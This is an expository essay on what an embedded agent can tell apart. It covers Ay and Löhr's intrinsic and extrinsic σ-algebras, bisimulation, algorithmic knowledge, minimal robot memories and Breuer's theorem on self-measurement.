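From states 4 and 5, the readings are like tosses of a fair coin. From state 1, the first reading is also a fair toss. The world then moves with equal probability to state 2, which always gives 0, or state 3, which always gives 1, so the second reading is another fair toss. From the third step on, the world is in state 4. No statistical test on the readings can therefore separate states 1, 4 and 5. States 2 and 3 differ from them, and from each other, in the first reading. The intrinsic atoms are therefore {1, 4, 5}, {2} and {3}, which gives eight distinctions.

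The extrinsic construction starts with the same three atoms. The probability of moving into {2} is ½ from state 1 and zero from every other state, so the first round separates state 1 from states 4 and 5. States 4 and 5 both stay in {4, 5} with certainty, so the construction stops with the atoms {1}, {2}, {3} and {4, 5}. These four atoms give sixteen distinctions, including "the world is in state 1", even though nothing the agent could ever observe depends on whether the world started in state 1 or state 4.

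The intrinsic σ-algebra is always contained in the extrinsic one, because the probability of any finite sequence of readings is an integral built from β and α, and both kernels are measurable with respect to the extrinsic σ-algebra. In a finite world, two states in the same extrinsic atom have the same distribution of readings and the same chance of moving into each extrinsic atom, so their later readings also have the same distribution. The two σ-algebras are equal exactly when the intrinsic one is closed under the dynamics. In the example it is not, because states 1 and 4 share an intrinsic atom but have different chances of moving into {2}.

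### A different dynamics that fits the data

Without closure, an agent that uses only intrinsic distinctions can't state the true transition probabilities of its world, but Proposition 10 of Ay and Löhr shows that it doesn't need them. If the set of world states is compact and the kernels are continuous, there is a different dynamics α′ that produces the same distribution of readings from every state under every sequence of actions. The extrinsic σ-algebra calculated with α′ is exactly the original intrinsic one. Finite worlds always meet these conditions.

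The proof works by choosing one representative from each class of equivalent states and letting every state in the class move as its representative does. In the example, if state 4 represents {1, 4, 5}, then all five states move to state 4, and the atoms {1, 4, 5}, {2} and {3} are closed under the new dynamics. If state 1 is the representative instead, states 1, 4 and 5 all move to 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the world keeps returning to those states. The readings are again a sequence of fair tosses. An agent could believe either version of the dynamics without ever seeing evidence against it. Compactness and continuity ensure that one can choose the representatives measurably. Without compactness, an α′ still exists but may be measurable only in a weaker sense.

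Ay and Löhr define an Umwelt by the intrinsic σ-algebra because the extrinsic one depends on facts about α that an agent could not learn even from infinitely many readings. An agent also cannot tell that its intrinsic distinctions are not closed under the real dynamics, and it can always imagine dynamics under which they are closed. The extrinsic σ-algebra is still useful to an engineer who knows α and wants to simplify a simulation of the world while preserving the world's real dynamics.

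The word "intrinsic" can mislead, though, because only someone who knows the mechanisms, here α and β, can calculate what it describes, as with a sensor's σ-algebra. An agent can distinguish whether the door is red without knowing that the distinction concerns a door.

Two extreme cases test whether the definition handles perception and action correctly. A passive observer has sensors but cannot influence the world, while a blind actor influences the world but has no sensors. Ay and Löhr's intrinsic σ-algebra gives the passive observer at least the distinctions its sensor generates, and sometimes more, as with the clock. It gives the blind actor no distinctions, because every state produces the same readings for it. Uexküll distinguished an animal's perceptual world from its effector world, so one might instead define a σ-algebra for each and combine them. Ay and Löhr reject the results of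 two such combinations. Taking the intersection would leave both agents with no Umwelt apart from the empty set and the set of all states. Taking the smallest σ-algebra containing both would give the blind actor a rich Umwelt of differences that only other observers could detect. Ay and Löhr's definition departs from a literal reading of Uexküll, for whom an animal's effects are part of its Umwelt, but it suits a theory of what an agent can tell apart.

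### Bisimulation

Computer scientists had already developed a close counterpart of the extrinsic σ-algebra, called bisimilarity. Two states of a random process are bisimilar if they look the same now and, for every action, have the same probability of moving into each class of bisimilar states. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) gives a definition of this form for processes with hidden states and visible outputs. If "look the same" means having the same distribution of readings, the extrinsic atoms of a finite world are exactly its classes of bisimilar states.

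For infinite worlds, the comparison involves labelled Markov processes, which have a set of states and a kernel for each of countably many actions. *A classification of bisimilarities for general Markov decision processes* (Moroni and Sánchez Terraf, 2024) calls a collection of sets stable if, for every set B in it, every action and every rational r, it also contains the set of states from which the action leads into B with probability greater than r. *The Zhou Ordinal of Labelled Markov Processes over Separable Spaces* (2020) notes that a σ-algebra is stable exactly when the kernels remain measurable with respect to it, which is the closure condition on α.

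The match is not immediate, because a labelled Markov process has no sensor. An observer can detect only whether an action succeeds, and an action can fail because the probabilities of the next states may add up to less than one. If every action always succeeds, the smallest stable σ-algebra contains only the empty set and the whole space. But one can represent the sensor by adding, for each set R in a suitable countable list of sets of readings, an action that succeeds with probability β(w; R) and leaves the state w unchanged. The smallest stable σ-algebra is then the extrinsic one, provided that the agent has only countably many actions.

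This connection lets us express extrinsic distinctions in words. Moroni and Sánchez Terraf restate a theorem that the smallest stable σ-algebra comes from a simple logic. Its formulas combine a statement that is always true, the word "and", and phrases of the form "action a leads, with probability greater than q, to a state where φ holds". In the five-state example, the formula "with positive probability, the next state is one that reads 0 with probability greater than one half" separates state 1 from state 4. It holds in state 1, which may lead to state 2, but not in state 4. An experimenter could check it by copying the world after one step and taking a reading from each copy. The agent gets only one reading at that step, and cannot tell from a single 0 whether the reading had to be 0.

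The earlier difficulty about partitions and σ-algebras also arises in this theory. Moroni and Sánchez Terraf discuss a process in which two states each lead to a uniformly distributed point between 0 and 1, but give different probabilities to one highly irregular set of points. Bisimilarity defined by partitions separates the two states, because other tests distinguish every point, so the irregular set is a union of cells. Bisimilarity defined by stable σ-algebras does not separate them, because the irregular set is not in the smallest stable σ-algebra. Ay and Löhr avoid this case by admitting only Borel sets on Souslin spaces.

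### Predictive state representations

The intrinsic σ-algebra corresponds to trace equivalence, under which two states are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for all sequences of observations, whatever the sequence of actions. Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009), in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove that bisimilar states are trace-equivalent but that trace-equivalent states need not be bisimilar. In their counterexample the observations are rewards. One process makes a random choice at its first step and another makes the same choice at its second, but in both the outcome affects the rewards only from the third step on. The reward sequences have the same distribution, so the starting states are trace-equivalent, but they are not bisimilar because after one step only the first process has made its choice. The result depends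 on the state being hidden. If the observer sees each state's identity, traces make finer distinctions than bisimulation, since even exact duplicates of a state have different names.

Castro and colleagues connect trace equivalence with predictive state representations, which Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed in the early 2000s. These describe the state of a process by predictions about it instead of by hidden variables. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. If a process has finitely many hidden states, it has a set of "core tests", no larger than the number of states, whose predictions determine the predictions for all tests. The five-state example needs only one number, the probability that the next reading is 0, because all later readings are fair coin tosses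 whatever the current state. That probability is ½ in states 1, 4 and 5, one in state 2 and zero in state 3.

The predictions for all tests, as functions of the world state, generate the intrinsic σ-algebra, so to this extent the match is exact. But a predictive state representation normally assigns predictions to histories of actions and observations. It doesn't require a set of world states, so it has no subsets of them to call distinctions. Castro and colleagues show that the two kinds of equivalence no longer differ when applied to beliefs, meaning probability distributions over hidden states. Two beliefs are trace-equivalent exactly when they are strongly bisimilar, which means that they give the same immediate predictions and remain strongly bisimilar after the agent updates them on any action and observation.

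Predictions about the whole future may include more than an agent can find out now. *Epistemic Memory* (2025) therefore contrasts predictive state representations with a relation based on the observations that the sensing actions available now would produce. States 2 and 3 of the clock both give silence at the next step, so an agent that can only wait cannot tell them apart yet, although the predictions for two steps ahead differ.

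### One start and one run

The intrinsic σ-algebra combines what different sequences of actions would reveal from the same starting state, but an agent can carry out only one of those sequences. This matters if finding out one thing destroys the evidence for another, but it makes no difference to Bob, who can always turn on the light and look.

Suppose a world contains two bits, x and y, and a display that starts blank. The agent can look at x, which shows x on the display and sets y to 0, or look at y, which shows y and sets x to 0. By looking at a bit first, the agent can learn its starting value. Any two of the four possible starting states produce different displays under at least one of these actions, so the intrinsic σ-algebra contains all sixteen sets of starting states, including "both bits were 1". But no sequence of actions answers that question for every starting state, because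 looking at one bit erases the starting value of the other.

The distinctions available in single runs are the empty set, the set of all four states, "x was 1", "x was 0", "y was 1" and "y was 0". These six sets do not form a σ-algebra, because the intersection of "x was 1" and "y was 1" is missing. The robot with two room sensors could combine its distinctions because it received both readings, but no agent in this world receives both. Once the agent has looked at x, it knows the present state of the world completely, so it is ignorant only about the past.

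The intrinsic σ-algebra correctly describes an agent that can restart the world from the same state or has many identical copies of the world. The same assumption is needed when there is noise. In the five-state example, {2} is an intrinsic atom, but state 2 lasts for only one reading. If all five starting states are equally likely and the first reading is 0, the probability that the world started in state 2 is 40 per cent, and no later reading changes it. Ay and Löhr describe the intrinsic σ-algebra as the information an agent can in principle obtain through its sensors, but "in principle" has to include these restarts.

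Edward Moore had found the same difficulty in 1956, in a study of experiments on simple machines. *Automata* (Calude and Calude, 2002) presents his example, a machine with four states that continuously displays 0 or 1. An experimenter who knows the design sends it a sequence of 0s and 1s and tries to work out which state it started in.

| State | Display | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
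|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The display identifies state 4 before any input. If the first input is 0, states 1 and 3 both move to state 4, and no later input can reveal which of them the machine started in. The starting states then fall into the classes {1, 3}, {2} and {4}. If the first input is 1, states 1 and 2 both move to state 3, and the classes are {1, 2}, {3} and {4}. For each pair of states, some experiment distinguishes them, so the intrinsic σ-algebra again contains all sixteen sets. But each experiment gives at most eight distinctions, and the lists for the two first inputs share four, so only twelve sets are available in single runs. "The machine started in state 1" is not one of them, although it is the intersection of {1, 3} and {1, 2}, which are both available. Choosing inputs in response to the display doesn't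 help, because states 1, 2 and 3 look the same when the experimenter chooses the first input.

Closure under intersection would not solve the problem. Calude and Calude also consider the same machine with a different display, which shows 1 only in state 3. An input of 1 now identifies state 4, the sequence 0, 1 identifies state 1, and the sequence 0, 0, 1 identifies state 2. These experiments divide the starting states into the classes {1, 2}, {3}, {4}; {2, 4}, {1}, {3}; and {1, 4}, {2}, {3}, respectively. At least one of them makes each of the sixteen sets of states available, so the available sets form a σ-algebra. Yet every experiment fails to separate at least two starting states, so an agent can get the answer to any one yes-or-no question it chooses, but not to all of them.

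A more accurate description of a single run therefore uses a family of σ-algebras, one for each rule the agent might use to choose actions from its readings. Partition logic, which grew out of work on such machines, keeps these σ-algebras as separate blocks and joins them only at the distinctions they share. Two questions can then be combined with "and" only if some block contains both. A passive observer has only one block, and for Bob the block for "turn on the light and look" contains all the others.

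Moore compared his result with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but the analogy is limited. Calude and Calude point out that someone could open Moore's machine and see which state it is in, whereas in quantum mechanics, assuming that such a definite state exists leads to a contradiction. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, notes that in classical physics a measurement can in principle disturb an object as little as one likes, for example by using a very light instrument on a very heavy object. The erasure in the two-bit world is therefore a feature of that world, not a consequence of measurement in general.

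### The agent outside its own world

Ay and Löhr also sketch how their construction applies to two agents that share a world. Each agent has its own sensor, memory and policy, and a single kernel α determines the next state of the shared world from both agents' actions. For each agent, the outer world includes the other agent's readings, memory and actions. Any set that belongs to both agents' intrinsic σ-algebras must be a set of states of the shared world.

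Suppose a robot raises a flag whenever its memory contains a fault code. A second robot that sees the flag can make the distinction "the first robot's memory contains a fault code". The first robot can see that its flag is up, but it cannot make the second robot's distinction, because its σ-algebra is defined on a world that does not include its own memory. If the flag goes up exactly when there is a fault code, "the flag is up" and "the memory contains a fault code" agree with probability one, and one can treat them as the same distinction. Ay and Löhr require the intersection of the two sets to have full probability, but that would apply only to events that are almost certain. For their purpose, the condition should be that the two sets differ with probability zero.

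This limit remains however the world states are chosen, unless the loop itself changes. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (2014), which uses a similar model, counts the agent's body as part of the world. The world state can also include the condition of a sensor, as with the lamp, and the intrinsic σ-algebra then shows whether some sequence of actions would reveal a fault. But the current reading, the memory, and the rules that update the memory and choose actions remain outside the world state. The model is still Cartesian, because the agent's thinking can't affect the world without an action, as the heat does in Soares's example, and the world can't damage the memory directly.

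The definition of the intrinsic σ-algebra relies on this separation. It compares the readings a world state would give under every possible sequence of actions, so the actions must be able to vary while the state stays fixed. If the agent's memory and policy are part of the state, the state determines the agent's actions, or their probabilities. The readings under a different sequence are then undefined until someone specifies which part of the state to change.

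## The distinctions a limited agent actually draws

A σ-algebra that contains A and B also contains their intersection, but an agent with one detector for A and another for B may have no part that responds to the intersection. Ay and Löhr acknowledge this gap with an example of two sensors, each active exactly when the world state is in its set. When both are active, the state must be in the intersection, but it is not clear that anything inside the agent makes this third distinction. A σ-algebra built from sensors and actions describes the distinctions that the agent's data make available, and which of these the agent actually draws depends on what it stores and computes.

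Suppose a robot has a smoke detector that turns on a red lamp and a heat detector that turns on a white lamp. Together, the lamps show which of four states the room is in, so they provide all sixteen distinctions among those states, including "there is both smoke and heat". But neither lamp shows this on its own, and a sprinkler connected to the red lamp would also run when there was smoke without heat. To make the sprinkler run only when both are present, an engineer has to add an AND gate, which is on exactly when both of its inputs are on. The gate gives the sprinkler a single component to respond to, whose state separates "smoke and heat" from the other three cases, though the machine as a whole still has the same sixteen distinctions.

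### Knowledge as correlation

In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers developed a definition of knowledge that applies even to a single logic gate. According to Rosenschein's *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (1985), the usual view was that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing that fact or can derive one from other stored sentences. His alternative, the situated-automata approach, examines how a machine's state correlates with the state of its environment. *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) defines knowledge by this correlation and treats the components of a digital machine as separate agents, starting from individual gates and delays. By this definition, an AND gate whose inputs signal smoke and heat "knows" that both are present whenever its output is on, although it stores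 no sentences.

*What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) defines knowledge using global states, each of which consists of the state of the environment and the local state of each component. A component knows a fact in a given global state if the fact is true in every global state in which the component has the same local state. This is Lee's K(E), except that the cells come from what the component stores instead of what a sensor reads.

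Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi developed interpreted systems, a framework that adds time. In *Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Vardi explain that a run gives the global state at every moment of one possible history, and a system is a set of runs. A point is a run and a time. An agent cannot distinguish two points if its local state is the same at both, and it knows whatever is true at every point it cannot distinguish from the present one.

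Unlike Ay and Löhr's world states, global states include the agent's memory, so "My memory contains a fault code" is an ordinary event. The agent always knows whether it has occurred, because the answer depends only on its local state. But what an agent knows at a given moment depends on which runs the system contains, just as what it could tell about the lamp depended on the choice of states. Someone else has to choose the runs, so Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge external. A designer can use it to reason about a machine, but the machine can't use it to answer questions.

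Fagin and colleagues also show that what agents can know depends on whether the facts in question affect the agents' own equipment. They ask whether a robot, Alice, can be unsure about a fact p and yet know that either p is true and another robot, Bob, knows it, or p is false and Bob doesn't know that it is false. Suppose that p is about the weather, and that the robots never forget and only observe their surroundings and then exchange reliable messages. If p were false, neither robot would know that it was false. But Bob could then tell Alice "I don't know p", and she could conclude that p was false. Conversation alone can't reveal a fact about the weather that the robots' combined observations left open, so p must be true. The same reasoning applies in every state in which Alice has this information, so she would know p, which contradicts the assumption that she is unsure about it.

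If p is instead "the line between Alice and Bob is working", this state of knowledge is possible. Alice sends a greeting and Bob receives it, so he knows p. Alice does not know whether the greeting arrived, but she knows that if the line were down, Bob could not tell whether the line was broken or she had sent nothing. The earlier argument fails here because Bob's message "I don't know p" could not reach her over a broken line.

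Knowledge as correlation satisfies the axioms of the modal logic S5. Whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows both what it knows and what it does not know. It also knows every logical consequence of its knowledge, which is the problem of logical omniscience. If the agent knows E, then every point with its present local state lies in E. If E implies F, those points also lie in F, so the agent knows F. Under this definition, a register that stores 8,051 also knows that the number is 83 × 97, and so does a sheet of paper with 8,051 written on it.

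### An encrypted bit

Encryption is a hard case for both σ-algebras and knowledge as correlation, because a message can determine a bit that its recipient has no practical way to find. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed such a scheme in the early 1980s. In a small example, the sender uses two public numbers, 21 and 20. To encrypt a bit, the sender randomly picks one of the twelve numbers below 21 that share no factor with it, squares it, multiplies the result by 20 if the bit is 1, and takes the remainder after dividing by 21. The result is always 1, 4 or 16 if the bit is 0, and 5, 17 or 20 if it is 1.

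An agent whose sensor delivers the encrypted bit has six possible readings, which generate 2⁶ = 64 distinctions. "The bit is 1" is one of them, because it is the union of the preimages of 5, 17 and 20. Because N = 21 is so small, the agent can also calculate the bit by dividing the reading by 3, one of N's factors. The remainder is 1 if the bit is 0 and 2 if the bit is 1.

In practice, N is the product of two secret primes with hundreds of digits each. "The bit is 1" belongs to the σ-algebra for the same reason as before, and anyone who has the primes can find the bit quickly. But no practical way is known for an ordinary computer to find it without them, and cryptographers assume that none exists, though nobody has proved it. By the Doob–Dynkin lemma, some function gives the bit for each reading, but an agent may be unable to calculate that function in a reasonable time. Given the reading,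 the probability that the bit is 1 is either 0 or 1, yet an agent without the primes can hardly do better than guess.

Some forms of encryption do remove the bit from the σ-algebra. Suppose the sender secretly tosses a fair coin and reverses the bit if the coin lands heads. Then "the bit is 1" is not a distinction, as with the light sensor whose wires might be crossed, and no amount of computing power would help. More computing power would help with the Goldwasser–Micali scheme, but not with the limits an agent faces because it is inside the system it observes.

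Replacing the reading with the agent's memory does not solve the problem. An agent that stores the reading 17 is in a local state that occurs only when the bit is 1, so by the correlational definition it knows the bit. Halpern and colleagues call this implicit knowledge and say it would probably have no practical use for an agent without the key.

### Algorithmic knowledge

To describe knowledge that an agent can use, Halpern and colleagues divide the agent's local state into an algorithm and data. The algorithm takes a statement and the data and answers "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of the statement if the answer is "Yes". "No" means the agent doesn't know the statement, which may still be true, and "?" means the agent can't work out whether it knows. An agent with the secret primes can answer "Yes" to whichever of "the bit is 0" and "the bit is 1" is true. Without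 the primes, a cautious agent answers "?" to both.

The algorithm has to be part of the local state because a correct program can exist without the agent knowing which program it is. For any given statement, either a program that always outputs "Yes" or one that always outputs "No" is correct. The agent could run either, but that would help only if it knew which one to trust.

An algorithm is sound if it answers "Yes" only when the agent implicitly knows the statement and "No" only when it does not. Without soundness, a "Yes" expresses only a belief, which may be false. But soundness is easy to achieve, because an algorithm that always answers "?" is sound. A complete algorithm never answers "?". If an algorithm is both sound and complete, algorithmic and implicit knowledge coincide, and the agent is again logically omniscient. Halpern and colleagues therefore also consider algorithms that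 are complete only for the statements and data that matter to a particular program.

Designers often rely on such a limited algorithm. Suppose a computer is meant to keep sending a message until it knows the recipient has it. In practice, it resends the message until it receives an acknowledgement. A message from a third computer may already imply that the recipient has the original, so the sender implicitly knows it can stop. But the program doesn't check for this, so it keeps sending.

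Algorithmic knowledge does not generally produce a σ-algebra. An algorithm may answer "Yes" to A and to B but "?" to "A and B", as in Ay and Löhr's example of the two sensors. The answer can also depend on wording. For example, an algorithm might answer "Yes" to "the number is 8,051" and "?" to "the number is 83 × 97", even though both are true in exactly the same states. Algorithmic knowledge therefore applies to sentences, and no collection of sets of states can fully describe it.

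We can still describe distinctions with sets if we look at the part of the agent that uses the answer. Suppose the agent must light a lamp exactly when the encrypted bit is 1. An agent that stores the reading but cannot decrypt it will sometimes set the lamp incorrectly, so the lamp's state does not separate "the bit is 1" from "the bit is 0", although the memory's state does. If the agent decrypts the bit correctly, the lamp's state separates them too.

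Computation also takes time. Halpern and colleagues require the algorithm to finish within one step of the run, so a longer calculation must span several local states. An agent that needs a year to factor N therefore has implicit knowledge of the bit throughout the year, but gains algorithmic knowledge of it only at the end.

### Counting internal states

An agent with k internal states can separate at most k classes of histories, however good its algorithm is, which gives at most 2ᵏ distinctions. If each reading is 0 or 1, there are 2ᵗ possible sequences of t readings. When 2ᵗ is greater than k, at least two of these sequences leave the agent in the same internal state. From then on, the same later readings will produce the same behaviour, or the same probabilities of each behaviour if the agent acts at random. For example, an agent with ten bits of memory has 1,024 states, so it cannot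 separate all 2,048 possible sequences of eleven readings. About a thousand one-megabyte images would fill a gigabyte of memory, leaving no room for the agent's program or world-model.

This is why a fixed-size memory cannot support a filtration for long, and why Fagin and colleagues regard finite-state machines as the standard example of agents that forget.

Forgetting also affects what other agents can know. If Bob can forget, Alice's state of knowledge is possible even when p is about the weather. Suppose she knows that Bob would never forget that p is true but might forget that p is false. He first tells her that he knows whether p is true, and later that he does not know that p is false. She can then conclude that either p is true and he knows it, or p is false and he has forgotten.

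The limit of k classes does not determine which histories the agent separates. Two internal states can record whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, however long the sequence. But no finite memory can keep an exact count of the 1s forever, because after t readings there are t + 1 possible counts. An agent could write the count in a notebook, but if the notebook is part of the world rather than the agent, the agent needs its sensors to read it.

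### The coarsest memory that can update itself

LaValle's information spaces are sets of possible internal states. The basic one, the history information space, contains complete histories, which grow longer with every step, so a robot needs to replace each history with a shorter label. Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle (2022), in *The Limits of Learning and Planning*, call a labelling sufficient if the present label, the action and the next observation always determine the next label. Otherwise, the robot would sometimes need a history it had already discarded to find the next label.

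A deterministic memory updates using only its present state, the action and the new observation, so it always produces a sufficient labelling of the histories it receives. An agent that needs to draw one set of distinctions between histories may therefore have to draw others to keep the first set up to date.

Suppose a robot watches a gate, and its sensor reports once a second whether a person has just passed. The robot has to keep a lamp on when exactly three people have passed, and off otherwise. The task requires only two classes of histories, one for lamp on and one for lamp off. These classes are not sufficient, because the current class and the next reading don't always determine the next class. The lamp is off after zero people and after two, but one more person means it should come on only if two had already passed. We can refine the classes until they are sufficient.

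1. Start with the classes "three people" and "any other number".
2. Separate "two people" from the second class, because one more person leads to "three people".
3. Separate "one person", because one more person leads to "two people".
4. Separate "no people", because one more person leads to "one person". The remaining histories have four or more people, and they stay in that class.

The result has five classes, which fit in three bits. It is the minimal sufficient refinement of the two original classes, meaning the coarsest sufficient labelling that separates everything the task separates. A robot with only four internal states could not do the task indefinitely, even though the task only requires the lamp to be on or off.

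Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) show in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* that minimal systems exist, up to a notion of equivalence, and are unique under general conditions. Uniqueness is easy to prove for a deterministic memory in which every history has a next label for every action and observation. Suppose two sufficient partitions both refine the task's classes. We can link any two histories that share a class in at least one partition, then merge all histories connected by a chain of these links. Linked histories remain linked after the same new action and observation, so the merged partition is also sufficient. It still refines the task's classes because linked histories always belong to the same task class. Merging all such partitions therefore gives a single coarsest one. If some observations can never follow some histories, the labels for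 those cases can be chosen freely, and several different memories may be equally small.

Applying the same procedure to the states of the world instead of the robot's histories produces the extrinsic σ-algebra. In a finite deterministic world, its atoms are the minimal sufficient refinement of the partition that the sensor generates.

A small memory can require a lot of computing to update. To remember an encrypted bit, an agent needs only two states, one for 0 and one for 1, while storing the encrypted reading itself takes far more. But choosing the right state requires decrypting the bit, and the framework puts no limit on that computation because it allows the update rule to be any function. An agent with limited computing power may be unable to work out what it can safely forget, and so may need more memory than the minimum.

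### Sensors that are sufficient for a task

Zhang and Shell (2020), in *Abstractions for computing all robotic sensors*, fix the task and search for every sensor sufficient for it, rather than fixing the sensor and reducing the memory. In their first example, a robot starts in one of three possible positions and has to reach a charger without falling down the stairs. A camera, a distance sensor or a scanning laser is enough, each with a different plan. With the distance sensor, the robot can tell the second position from the other two. If it started from one of those two, it never finds out which, but it still reaches a charger. If the robot is allowed to bump into walls, it needs no sensor.

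The search represents each sensor as a cover, whose sets each contain the observations that a reading leaves possible. It builds a tree of possible beliefs, starting from the set of world states the robot might be in and following every available action and every set of observations that a reading might fail to separate. It works backwards from the beliefs that lie entirely inside the goal and keeps the covers for which some plan is certain to succeed. If a reading merges two observations at one point in the plan, it must also merge them wherever else both can occur.

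Zhang and Shell tested the program on a version of the charging task with 22 states and 11 observations. It produced an "upper cover" with 767 entries. Each entry is one of the 2,047 possible non-empty sets of observations, and lists observations that a single reading may leave open. Any selection of entries that covers all 11 observations is a sufficient sensor. The entries must include the 11 sets with a single observation, since a robot can always treat an exact reading as a vaguer one. Adding any combination of the other 756 entries to these 11 gives a sufficient sensor, so there are at least 2⁷⁵⁶ such sensors.

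Some of the sensors are familiar, such as one that works like satellite positioning and one that detects contact with a wall. Others can't be built with any known hardware. One would have to tell whether the robot is facing west in one cell or north in another, which a distance sensor could not do. In a second task, on a circular track with a rotating beacon, Zhang and Shell restricted the search to sensors that could be built with a timer. They found 2,183 candidates for a noiseless timer and 235,807 for a noisy one.

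The search shows which distinctions the data must allow for some plan to succeed. It does not limit the plan's memory, so a sensor on the list may still be insufficient for a robot with few internal states. Zhang and Shell also acknowledge that the method is practical only for small problems.

### Agents computed by their environment

An embedded agent has a limit that does not depend on how many internal states its designer gives it. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive such a limit from the fact that the environment computes the agent. The big world hypothesis is that the world is so much larger than any agent that the agent should keep adapting instead of settling on a fixed solution.

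Lewandowski and colleagues model the environment as an unbounded collection of cells that can simulate any computer program and in which every cell follows the same local rule. An example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white squares in which each square's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a pattern in a finite region of cells. Predicting that region k steps ahead requires knowing the region and the surrounding cells that could influence it within k steps. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if these surrounding cells are exactly the agent's input cells, the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory that interacts with a partially observable environment. In such a model, anything that could damage the agent's memory must also arrive through the input cells.

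An agent that occupies a finite region has finitely many configurations, so it cannot produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. For example, with a constant input, a deterministic agent with k internal states must eventually repeat itself with a period of at most k. A larger region raises k, but the environment is unbounded, so every finite agent has this limit. The same limit would apply to a finite machine outside the world, but embedding explains why every agent has to be finite and adds two restrictions. An agent has a minimum size, so it can't read arbitrarily small parts of its environment, and the environment may need several steps to compute one step of the agent. The agent therefore generally cannot observe the world at the world's own level of detail or speed.

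Lewandowski and colleagues also propose interactivity, a measure of an agent's ability to keep adapting. Let K(s) be the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence s, and K(s | p) the length of the shortest one that may also use a sequence p. An agent's interactivity is K(future) − K(future | past), where "future" and "past" are sequences of its inputs and outputs. Interactivity is high when the future is complex but much easier to describe given the past. One of their theorems is that, apart from constants, an agent's maximum interactivity lies between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity.

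The proof of the upper limit assumes that the agent generates the whole sequence, but the sequence includes inputs from the environment. Suppose the environment repeats a random string of a million bits, and an agent with very little memory copies each input to its output. The second million steps take about a million bits to describe on their own, but almost none if the first million steps are known. The interactivity is about a million bits, far more than the agent's capacity. The proof's assumption is reasonable for an agent whose only input is its own previous output.

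The experiments use an agent of this kind. They approximate interactivity by training a predictor to forecast the agent's actions and measuring how much smaller its errors are when it keeps learning than when it is frozen. A second theorem states that an agent is suboptimal if it stops learning. For the predictor, this follows directly from the measure, because the difference in errors is zero once it stops learning. Policies built from deep linear networks sustained their interactivity and improved with size, especially with depth, while nonlinear networks with the common ReLU activation collapsed. Lewandowski and colleagues caution that instability in their training method may partly explain this gap. Since the agent observes only its own actions, the experiments do not measure which states of an outside world it can tell apart.

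## What an observer cannot tell apart in a system that contains it

An observer here is any physical part of a system whose state serves as a record of that system. If the states of the world include the observer's memory, as the global states of Fagin and colleagues do, we can ask which world states the observer can tell apart by its present state, since whatever it has learned must be stored there.

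A system made up of a lamp and an observer with one bit of memory has four states, since the lamp is on or off and the memory holds 1 or 0. The observer can distinguish these states only by what its memory holds. Apart from the empty set and the set of all four states, the only sets it can distinguish are the two states in which the memory holds 1 and the two in which it holds 0, so it cannot tell the states in which the lamp is on from those in which it is off.

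### Breuer's theorem

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all present states of a system that contains it. The result covers classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or randomly. Mayburov (2008), in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse*, describes the theorem using a restriction map R, which takes a state s of the whole system to the state R(s) of the observer alone.

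1. The observer is a proper part of the system, so at least two different states of the whole, s and s′, have the same restriction.
2. The observer's record of the system is its own present state.
3. If R(s) = R(s′), the record is the same in both cases, so the observer cannot distinguish s from s′.

The conclusion follows at once, and it doesn't depend on how fast, accurate or intelligent the observer is.

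R is a sensor map whose readings are the observer's own states. Every set in the σ-algebra that R generates is the preimage of some set of observer states, so it contains both s and s′ or neither. The full σ-algebra on the states of the whole contains a set that separates s from s′, so the σ-algebra that R generates is strictly smaller.

The σ-algebra generated by R is also an upper limit on what the observer can distinguish. *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) states the assumption that an observer can tell apart any two of its own states. An observer that cannot read part of its memory can distinguish less.

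Mayburov explains the classical case by the observer having fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system. This explanation works for finite systems, but in an infinite system a part can have as many states as the whole. The theorem still holds for infinite systems because it depends on what R ignores, not on the number of states.

For quantum systems, Breuer also concludes that an observer cannot measure the EPR correlations between itself and an outside system. These correlations, named after Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, occur between entangled systems and show up only in measurements on both. In Mayburov's model, a particle's spin is up or down, and the observer's record comes to match it. The particle and observer may end up in an entangled combination of "up, recorded as up" and "down, recorded as down", or in a mixture that is one or the other with some probability.

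An outside experimenter can measure a joint quantity of the pair. When the weights are equal, the result is always +1 for a suitable entangled pair, but +1 or −1 with equal probability for the mixture. Ten pairs from the mixture have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of all giving +1, so the experimenter can soon tell which kind of pair a source produces. The observer inside the pair cannot make this measurement, at least not while it records the spin, because quantum mechanics does not allow both at once.

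Breuer and Mayburov disagree about what R should be for a quantum observer. Breuer uses the partial trace, a standard way of averaging over everything outside the observer. Mayburov argues that the observer instead ends up in one of the two record states at random. Both accept that the observer cannot distinguish two states with equal restrictions, but they differ on which states those are.

### Counting the states that look alike

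Suppose the observer consists of n bits and the rest of the system of m bits. The whole has 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ states and the observer has 2ⁿ, so each observer state is compatible with 2ᵐ states of the whole. With 10 bits inside and 20 outside, the whole has about 1.07 billion states, and each of the observer's 1,024 states is compatible with about a million of them. If the observer's n-bit record were some other function of the whole state, some records might be compatible with more states than others, but the average over all 2ⁿ possible records would still be 2ᵐ.

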